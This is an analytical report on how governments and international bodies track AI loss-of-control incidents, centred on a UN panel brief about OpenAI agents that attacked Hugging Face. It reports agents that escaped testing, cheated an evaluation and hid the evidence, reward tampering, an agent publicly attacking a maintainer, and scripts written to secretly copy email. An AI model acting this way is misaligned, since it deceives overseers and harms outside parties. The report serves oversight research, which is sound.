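UN members agreed on the idea of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at a summit in 2024, and the General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's website. The panel publishes annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter thematic briefs on new issues. Both are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting at which governments discuss AI policy. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, describes the members' task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, in a way that informs policy without prescribing it. The mandate covers only non-military AI, so the panel can consider an accident at a company but might be unable to help a small state that suspected a foreign army of sending AI agents into its networks.

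Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly voted on it in February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows people from all five UN regions, with backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and government. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

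Guterres promised that all 40 nominees would act independently of any government, company or institution, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. His list included a head of research at Google DeepMind and a researcher from Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI.

Ukraine abstained in the vote and raised concerns about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and complained that the selection had not been transparent (Euronews, 2026). The American objection matters more for assessing incidents because most of the developers whose records the panel would want to see are American.

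### What the panel concluded

The panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It called the text an "advance unedited version" and said it would post updated versions.

Much of the panel's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams quotes in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and making it more competent usually helps. A misaligned system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user intended. Making it more competent can make matters worse, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The panel presents the Hugging Face attack as a documented case of misalignment.

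Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together in a real system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepted the simple immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. But it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, safeguards designed today may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

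The panel was more cautious about the future. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. It does not predict a severe case or give a probability or date for one, but it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reports that some experts find the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, plausible while others find them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The panel does not report how its own 40 members divide on the question.

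The panel sensibly declined to invent a number, but this leaves a government with little help in deciding how much to spend on precautions. The panel also makes no recommendations, because prescribing policy is outside its mandate. It reviews the methods used in other high-risk fields, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and offers them as options.

### Where the evidence came from

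*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation with Redwood Research, and wider research, according to the panel's web page. The page mentions no transcripts, interviews or visits of the panel's own, so the panel seems to have relied entirely on what others had made available.

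The limits that METR and Redwood had accepted did not apply to the panel, so it could cover May to July, include the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and name the safeguards that failed. Its evidence for these added parts was weaker, because the panel apparently had only OpenAI's account of events inside the company before and after the period the investigators covered.

The claim about training has a similar weakness. OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, so no outsider is known to have examined it for this attack. The panel explains in general how training can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and in reward tampering it interferes with whatever assigns the score. This makes the panel's explanation plausible, and OpenAI itself came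 to blame misaligned strategies rather than weak security alone. But the panel could not test whether training had caused this attack, because it could not run the models again or look at how OpenAI had rewarded them.

In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel describes the agents' shared goal as cheating on an evaluation and concealing the evidence. Wijk and colleagues were more specific in METR's report. They wrote that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would mark them, and that many had tasks that were impossible to complete. An official who read only the panel's summary of the motive could miss that a better-built test might have prevented some of the behaviour.

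Press reports also made the numbers easy to misread. Both dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* and Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* dated the breach to between May and July but repeated METR's counts of agents and messages, which cover only 8 to 13 July. Readers could easily have mistaken six days of traffic for three months' worth.

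The panel's brief came 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and 62 days after OpenAI took responsibility, according to the dates in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Because the panel used METR's report of 26 August, the 26 days between that report and the brief are a fairer measure of its pace. That is quick for 40 people in many countries who had first met only in March. But the brief came ten weeks after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, too late to serve as an early warning of that attack.

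An assessor that works from published evidence also knows only what developers have chosen to disclose. OpenAI had already told Services Australia about the Medicare breach when the panel published its brief, but the public didn't learn of it until three days later.

### Funding and declarations of interest

Critics had questioned the panel's independence well before the brief. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. The panel had not published how much each gave, on what conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. There were also no declarations of individual members' interests. The critics, who work at Umeå University in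 Sweden, objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust. They said that none of this was evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the integrity of the panel's most prominent members.

Other scientific bodies ask more of their members. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' disclosure forms, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, collects confidential declarations, and a standing committee reviews them. The Umeå group wants the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must stand aside. Such rules would have been useful in September, when a panel whose proposed members included a Microsoft employee assessed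 a company in which Microsoft has a large investment.

Four days after the brief, the British newspaper Byline Times took the criticism further. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but this does not mean it conceded that they had changed a finding. It is also hard to predict how such ties would bias the panel, since a funder of OpenAI might prefer a mild verdict on the company and a funder of its rival Anthropic might not mind a harsh one. Readers could judge this better if the panel published its members' ties one by one, as the Umeå group had asked in July.

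Some conflicts of interest may be hard to avoid because the field has few leading experts and many bodies want the same ones. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a post on a personal blog, traces Bengio's roles in Britain. Bengio chaired an AI safety report commissioned by the British government. The government then planned to give the institute he founded a £720,000 contract without competition. He also joined the advisory board of a funding programme and leads a project that the programme pays for. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks whether anyone checks them in combination. The same question applies to the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs.

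The panel is also meant to be independent of states. By comparison, governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding. In July they could not tell whether the AI panel's texts would need similar approval. The September press release largely answers this question by stating that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

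Because governments do not approve the AI panel's brief, any of them can ignore it without contradicting itself, whereas a government that has approved a sentence in a climate report will find it awkward to reject the sentence later. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity also each have a plenary of all member states, which decides their rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. If he is right, the panel started without clear rules on its members' interests because there was no assembly of states above it to impose them, which is also part of the reason governments did not edit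 its brief.

States did try to limit the panel's secretariat, the staff who support its members. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to leave this job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted other UN agencies involved. The secretariat now includes staff from two such agencies, but the office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates it. The press release says it does not direct the scientific work, though it may give "substantive support" if the panel asks. The Umeå researchers want a clear separation, since the office has its own policy mandate.

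### Whether the agents or the company failed

In October three of the Umeå researchers, who had earlier addressed the panel's funding, criticised the brief itself. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel attributed a company's failure to its AI system. In their view, the system worked as built, since its makers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They would rather see governments hold developers liable, because that doesn't require an opinion on whether AI might one day escape human control. They add that startling stories about machine behaviour help developers advertise how powerful their models are.

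Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour and does not mean to suggest a humanlike mind. But elsewhere in the brief it likens the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for arguing oneself into a convenient conclusion, and writes that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning shows only what text was plausible given its training data and context, and is not evidence of intention.

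The worry about language is reasonable, especially when readers get the brief second-hand. *ONU alerta* (2026), from the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa, quotes the experts in Spanish as calling the agents' behaviour malicious. An official who read that without the disclaimer might look for a malicious person behind the attack, though METR's investigators had found none.

But the panel's main point doesn't depend on what goes on in an agent's "mind". The records show that the agents took actions their own written reasoning had identified as unauthorised, and tried to hide them. Whoever is to blame, a system that does this is harder to supervise than one that makes random mistakes. The critics also understate how far the panel agrees with them. Its default interpretation was neglected security, and in its disclaimer about language it attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices"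 about training, testing and deployment.

The panel discusses liability but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company to pay. A small state would probably also find it hard to sue a company based abroad. It could still pursue OpenAI for negligence and ask whether the next model will behave the same way, because these are separate questions.

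The critics' question about why the panel chose this incident first is harder to answer. In July they complained that the Preliminary Report gave much more space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use. A government whose hospitals rely on a program that misreads scans needs outside advice just as much, but the panel has issued no brief on such a case.

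### What governments have done with it

The brief gave governments without experts a free explanation of a complicated event, along with methods from other industries that they could consider adopting. The panel also pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which matters particularly to small states. But an official worried about her own country's servers would have needed technical details that would let an administrator find and close a weakness, and a scientific panel's general assessment is not a substitute for those.

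No government appears to have publicly based a decision on the brief so far. Guterres endorsed it on the day it came out and encouraged experts from AI developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX. On the same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. Diplomats usually negotiate such texts in advance, so the brief probably had little influence on it. Governments are due to discuss the panel's findings at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027 according to Legit.ng, ten months after the attack.

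A body that states appoint has some advantages over a private one. Every UN member could vote on the panel's members, so an official from a small country can cite it in a negotiation without appearing to side with an American company or with an American non-profit that depends on such companies for access. The panel can also keep publishing even if a developer dislikes its last brief. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Britain told the General Assembly that trust in the panel's independence was essential if governments were to use its reports widely, and Iran asked that developing countries be heard. METR does not answer to a comparable group of states, and states have no say in who works there.

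States appointed the panel, but that has not given it access to any developer's records. It has no known power to demand them, and the United States, which has the most influence over the main developers, is hostile to it. The American representative told the General Assembly that her country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, Inquirer reported.

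When the Preliminary Report came out in July, the UN promised regular assessments and thematic briefs as AI developed. The September brief seems to be the only one so far. The panel's website listed no other at the end of that month, and in late November Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* was still citing it. The same article describes a newer incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The panel does not appear to have published a brief on that incident, the Medicare breach or the agents' messages on DSEwiki.

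## Public incident monitors and the proposal for an international one

The UN panel has studied one incident in depth. Other organisations run monitors that keep an ongoing record of as many AI incidents as they can find. Anyone can use these monitors for free, and the organisations don't need developers' permission to run them. That makes them the easiest outside source for a government without AI experts to start using. But most of their information comes from journalists and social media users, and software does much of the sorting.

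### How news reports become incident records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, started its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the aim is to track incidents in real time from reports in reputable international news outlets. Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, supplies the data and groups articles about the same event together. The monitor treats an event as an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and as a hazard if the harm is only possible. Users can filter the entries by country, industry, type of harm, the people affected and how much the system did on its own.

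The OECD describes the monitor as automated and still labels it a beta version. It also asks readers not to present the contents as the official view of the organisation or its member countries. An official who cites an entry in a negotiation is therefore citing an automated interpretation of news reports, without the OECD's endorsement.

The monitor's trend figures need the same care, because they measure news coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk at the AAAI conference on AI research, reported that the number of incidents in the monitor was rising but had stayed stable as a share of all AI news events. By late September 2026 the share had gone down, according to the monitor's front page. Neither finding shows whether AI is becoming safer. For example, the share falls if newspapers print more stories about AI investment, even if the amount of harm stays the same. The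 OECD also changed its method in November 2024, so a comparison across that date may partly reflect the change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* makes more modest use of the data, sorting the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracking how press attention moves between them.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, editors review it, and one incident can have several reports. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows that the numbering had reached 1,697 by late September 2026. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. In this case a person misused a working product, and no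 AI agent acted on its own. A government worried about police surveillance would want such cases recorded, but one looking for AI agents that break into servers would have to sort through many of them.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) note in *Scheming in the wild* that editors can take days, weeks or even months to add a report to an incident database. They also expect databases that depend on the news to favour stories that are novel or emotive, or that involve a death or another easily measured harm. The Medicare breach had none of these features until a prime minister announced it.

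### One attack, three entries

The OECD's monitor covered the Hugging Face attack several times in the summer of 2026. Its first entry appears to be *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, dated 25 July. That was 12 days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents, nine days after it disclosed the intrusion, and four days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. A delay of this length does little harm to a historical record, but the monitor cannot provide early warning because its software relies on published news.

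On 6 August the OECD added a second entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, and on 23 August a third, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*.

| Date of entry | What the summary describes | AI principles at issue | Types of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | One OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face over several days | Robustness and digital security; accountability | Economic or property; reputational |
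| 6 August | OpenAI agents that coordinated for months and attacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face | Robustness and digital security; safety | Economic or property; reputational |
| 23 August | Models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that attacked outside platforms, and an investigation by the state of Alabama | Robustness and digital security; privacy and data governance | Human or fundamental rights; economic or property; reputational |

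The software probably treated new disclosures in August as new events. Anyone who counts entries will therefore count the same attack at least three times, and a search for harm to human rights will find only the third entry.

The summaries also differ on who did what. The first refers to a single agent, but the outside investigators later counted about 700. The third combines separate cases, so a hurried reader could think Meta's and Anthropic's models also attacked Hugging Face. The explanation below that summary mentions only OpenAI's models.

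The summaries and the explanations of why each event counts as an incident are marked "AI generated". The labels for principles, industries and harms are not, but software probably chose those too, since the OECD calls the whole monitor automated. The entries don't name any human reviewer. All three entries predate METR and Redwood's report of 26 August, so none could include its findings about motive. An official could reasonably use the entries as an index to the press coverage, but she would need to read the articles and the investigators' report before repeating any details to a minister.

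### What the news leaves out

In late September 2026 the monitor's language filter offered Arabic, English, French and German, but not Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Russian, Hindi or Swahili. An incident in a country that uses one of the missing languages would appear in the monitor only if an outlet publishing in one of the four available languages reported it.

The location menu in the OECD's monitor is a rough guide to its coverage. It lists about 130 countries and territories, including the Cayman Islands and the Holy See, but omits about a third of the UN's members, including Tanzania, Mozambique, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the menu contains only places with at least one entry, which seems likely but which the OECD does not state there, the monitor has recorded at least one AI incident in the Holy See but none in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has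 more than 100 million people. Iceland and Kazakhstan are missing too, so poverty is only part of the reason.

Suppose a welfare office in Mozambique buys a program that wrongly stops some people's payments. Those people may not know that software made the decision. A local radio station may report the story in Portuguese or Makhuwa as an ordinary mistake, and the international press may never hear of it. The monitor would then have nothing to classify, and a donor or regulator who used it to decide where AI does harm would find no record of this case. A government in this position can easily conclude from the missing records that no incidents occurred. It may learn more from complaints to its own ombudsman.

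### What users post about their own AI systems

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built its Loss of Control Observatory to avoid relying on news reports. Users often post screenshots of AI systems behaving strangely, and the Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for them. It looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

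Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the team collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI along with words for scheming, shock or alarm and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked more like scheming, or something close to it, than like an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The team used software to merge posts about the same incident and checked 14 widely shared cases by hand, which left 698 incidents.

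Of the 698 cases, 516 scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level at which the evidence ought to concern a sceptical expert, and none scored 9. An official could treat those 30 as worth reading and the rest as leads.

The only incident that scored 8 began when an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library with about 130 million downloads a month. A volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

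To check the scoring, the team compared two human experts' marks for 52 posts with those of nine language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint mark at 0.77. This is a respectable result and more than the OECD has published on its entries, but 52 posts is a small sample. The team also picked the posts to cover every type of behaviour, so the test cannot be used to estimate how many of the 698 incidents are false alarms. Only about one screened post in 200 scored high enough to count, so even a small error rate could mean that a large share of the 698 are false alarms. Claude features in several of the incidents, so it was also judging posts about itself, much as GPT-5.6 Sol helped to investigate an attack in which it had taken part.

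Some errors are in the posts themselves, since someone can forge a screenshot or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. Links to shared conversations are harder to fake, but they rarely cover the agents that work with files and servers. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but together the reports can reveal a problem. The comparison is fair for collecting reports, but Britain's medicines regulator can also take a suspicious pattern to the manufacturer and demand answers, which the Observatory can't do.

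The monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold and posts expressing general annoyance with AI grew 1.3-fold, so a rise in complaining does not account for the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rest could come from more capable models, more people using agents, a change in how models tend to behave, or a change in what people bother to post. They cannot separate these causes because they don't know how many times an AI system could have schemed but did not, a number only developers could supply.

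The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to figures released in August and reported in The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). It had already recorded 319 in the month to 12 March, so unless "more than 300" means a much larger number, July's count was about the same, and the count had dropped in between. This pattern is less alarming than a steady climb, and it suggests that governments should ask for the whole series before reacting to one month.

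The word "control" can also mislead, because the Observatory counts far milder events than the UN panel means by "loss of control". Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one of the Observatory's more than 1,600 "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026 so far, in which a personal agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place. Most of the harm in the Observatory's own paper was also limited or easy to repair, with exceptions such as the deletion of a system that held two and a half years of student work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain the damage in the more serious cases just as well as scheming does.

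A severity scale is still needed. The think tank IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its warning scale, and its *AI Loss of Control Risk* explains the lower levels. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 2 seems broad enough to include both an agent that deletes one user's files against orders and the coordinated attack in July, so it would give little help to a minister who needs to rank the two.

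The Observatory also has gaps in its coverage of poorer countries. Most of its 2026 cases came from software developers who use AI at work and post about it on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of what happens in health care, education and government. They expected to find more on Reddit and GitHub, but developers use those sites too. A nurse whose hospital has bought a faulty program is unlikely to appear in data from any of the three sites.

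### A monitor that belongs to no state

On 23 June 2026, five researchers proposed an international organisation that would monitor AI systems for loss of control and be independent of both states and developers (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026). OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal four days earlier, but nobody knew of it yet. The researchers wrote the proposal, *Signals in the Noise*, for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and based it on published research and 14 interviews with experts in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and the documentation of human rights abuses.

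The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what was said but not to name who said it. This probably made the experts more candid, but it prevents readers from checking how many of them held a given view. The researchers describe their framework as exploratory, and say they could not assume that their interviewees understood machine learning. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who leads the work on the Observatory, was the researchers' expert adviser, so their praise for it is not independent.

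The organisation would only monitor. It would continuously track what the most capable AI systems are doing, notice when one exceeds its authorisation, and tell the people concerned while they can still step in. Bollinger and colleagues rule out regulation, and they leave incident response to others because they think a body designed to both monitor and respond would do neither well. The Future Society, a non-profit that advises mainly middle-sized powers, instead campaigns for cross-border arrangements that combine common reporting and early warning with a coordinated response. The difference matters in practice to a poor state. Services Australia could call in penetration testers on the day it needed them, but a ministry that has none could be unable to act on even an excellent warning.

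The proposal also covers only AI systems that act outside human direction. It excludes people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so a government that suspected a hostile state of sending agents into its networks would have to look elsewhere. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Bollinger and colleagues admit that open-source investigators have no established method for telling a misaligned system from one that a person has hijacked or a company has staged for publicity. Interviewees mentioned a social network marketed as being only for AI agents, where people turned out to be running or directing many of the accounts.

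Within these limits, the organisation would pay attention to small failures. In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a working environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as a clear example of an authorised system going further than anyone intended, and as the kind of event that a monitor built for catastrophes would overlook. Shaffer Shane and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the full details are not public and that the agent might simply have failed to understand the task. An organisation that collects many small events will face this ambiguity constantly, and it would need to state its doubts about individual cases when it publishes incident counts.

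Much of the evidence the researchers list is ordinary. Besides users' posts, it includes public code, technical records of how the internet is connected, incident databases, and institutional paperwork such as procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. The paperwork can help reveal a slow kind of failure, in which an authorised AI system comes to make decisions that nobody meant to hand over because staff have stopped checking its work. Finding this in a finance ministry takes a good auditor, which many countries without an AI laboratory have.

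States without advanced AI could contribute to an international monitor as well as read it, partly because collecting public evidence requires no secret powers and no contract with a developer. National governments, state AI institutes, universities, civil society groups and individuals would each gather what they could, using shared standards, and AI tools would help sort the evidence before people judged it. Bollinger and colleagues call this design federated. They compare it with disease surveillance, where many local sites report to a network because no central office could detect every outbreak, and with the open-source work that the International Atomic Energy Agency does alongside its inspections.

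A federation could also reduce the language problem. A Mozambican member would hear the radio story about the welfare office and know whom to call. But the federation would have to pay its members properly. One interviewee said that even expert teams in the more established field of detecting fake videos were "hanging on by a thread". If a monitor relies on volunteers in poor countries while its paid analysts are in London and San Francisco, its coverage will soon resemble that of the existing monitors.

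Public evidence is limited, so Bollinger and colleagues turn to the state AI institutes for the rest. These have technical staff, official standing and working relations with developers. Developers trust Britain's institute enough to let it test models before release. The institutes could check the monitor's methods, bring governments together, and offer the most realistic route to data that companies don't publish. Most can't compel a company to hand anything over, however, so their access depends on companies' continued goodwill. Developers might also insist that an institute not share what they show it.

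Using national institutes as bridges also weakens the monitor's claim to independence from states. Each institute answers to its own government, which may have reasons to protect a national champion or keep an embarrassing breach quiet. The monitor would need rules for when an institute declines to pass on information. An institute may also have no information to pass on. Australia's institute did not know about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, so a monitor that depended on it would have waited at least as long.

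### Who would pay for it

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the international monitor would cost about $50 million over its first two to three years. They justify the figure by comparing the monitor to other highly technical safety organisations, but they do not name those organisations or break down the cost. At the rate OpenAI reported in October for searching its own records, that sum would last less than 100 days. The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair because the monitor would not be searching 50 petabytes of transcripts, but it shows that even a well-funded outsider could not come close to repeating a developer's own inquiry.

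Most of the money would come from philanthropic foundations, which can commit for longer than an elected government and have less reason to ignore incidents at home. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that foundations answer to no electorate and can change their priorities suddenly. Those that already fund AI safety hold particular views about which risks matter, and most of them are in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain. The researchers expect that analysts' priorities would drift towards their funders' concerns.

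They therefore want a limit on the share that any one funder or region may contribute, and a governing body able to enforce it. They don't propose a number. A limit of 60 per cent for one region would change nothing, whereas a limit of 25 per cent would force the organisation to raise three quarters of its money outside the United States. Money from elsewhere carries its own risks, and the researchers mention foundations close to Gulf sovereign wealth, Chinese technology companies and European industrial policy. They propose mixing the sources so that no one interest dominates. That is sensible, but it may be slow, and a strict limit could leave the organisation much smaller than planned.

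Governments could fund the monitor jointly through existing international bodies, so that it would not depend on any one government. Bollinger and colleagues want company money that arrives through an intermediary foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants) to be treated as cautiously as money that comes directly from the developer. This rule would be worth copying, provided that funders have to disclose where their own money comes from, because otherwise the monitor could not tell which gifts the rule applied to.

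The monitor would welcome donated computing power, access to models and loans of technical staff, but only under written agreements that give the donor no influence over what it studies or publishes. The proposal warns especially about computing power, because an organisation that runs on a developer's machines cannot assess that developer independently. METR and Redwood's investigation, which used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, would probably fail this test. The new monitor might also fail it in its first large case, unless it had set aside money to pay the normal price for computing.

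The Observatory, which the researchers want others to build on, would not meet the funding rules either, because the British government's AI Security Institute paid for its development. There is no sign that this has softened any finding. But a single government could end the grant, and a foreign ministry with doubts about Britain might discount the results.

### What the monitor could not see

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the organisation would have no power to demand the most revealing evidence, held in the records of developers and cloud companies. They concede that public evidence alone is not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It is more useful for tracking gradual trends and finding less severe failures. As more AI systems run on private machines instead of in the cloud, outsiders will see even less.

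The researchers give two different answers on how to get access to the closed records. In the chapter on governance, they argue that companies are unlikely to share such data voluntarily and that regulation is the only realistic route in the long run. In the recommendations, they judge a legal duty unlikely to pass in the current political climate and prefer voluntary sharing, modelled on how banks exchange signs of fraud. The two positions are compatible if voluntary sharing is a stopgap. Since June, a legal duty has come to look more likely than the researchers expected, at least in some places. Australia plans to require rapid disclosure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report. But under such a law the reports would go to the Australian government, and the monitor would still need permission to see them.

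Their claims about what outsiders can do today are also in tension. The executive summary states that none of the three most promising kinds of detection needs help from developers or security services. But the kind in which interviewees had most confidence depends on traffic to the companies that run the most capable models, and the researchers write that those companies are the ones able to see it. An official weighing the proposal should probably discount that kind of detection and judge the proposal on users' reports, public records and institutional paperwork, which outsiders can collect.

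The organisation would also attract spies, because it would hold unpublished evidence about many companies and governments. Bollinger and colleagues want its security planned from the start and its more detailed detection methods kept within a restricted group. The two incidents at METR suggest that this security would take a sizeable part of the budget. Restricting the methods would also mean that a small state outside the group had to accept some warnings without knowing how the analysts had reached them.

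The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how useful the monitor would have been. It would have missed the Medicare breach, which left no public trace. It could have learned of the Hugging Face attack when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and might then have sent member governments a short, careful notice well before the OECD's entry of 25 July. The best case for it is DSEwiki, the German wiki where moderators were already deleting the agents' public posts in June, about three months before the Nightingale researchers published their report. If the moderators had known where to report thousands of strange pages, somebody might have asked OpenAI about its agents before the attack in July.

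## Hiring evaluators and sharing government institutes

An international monitor would have no power to make a developer open its records. Some public bodies have that power, or at least the developer's trust, but lack the staff to make full use of it. The European Union has hired outside evaluators to help. A state that cannot compel developers to give a contractor access may instead try to borrow expertise from a government with its own institute.

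### What the EU bought

In 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, invited bids for technical help. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots, five covering one kind of risk each and the sixth covering software to test AI agents. For each risk, the contractor holds workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur and at what point officials should worry. It also builds tests that stay private to the Commission and gives regular briefings on new models, safeguards and incidents. The Office can order larger work, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The notice doesn't list incident investigations, though the Office could perhaps order one the same way.

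The tender was worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives an amount for each lot. SamuelK works for a company that helps bidders, and the Commission may have agreed different prices. Some winners announced their own contracts, including FAR.AI in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and Technopolis Group in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found others in procurement records.

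| Lot | Value at tender | Organisations known to have won work |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Not known |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not known |
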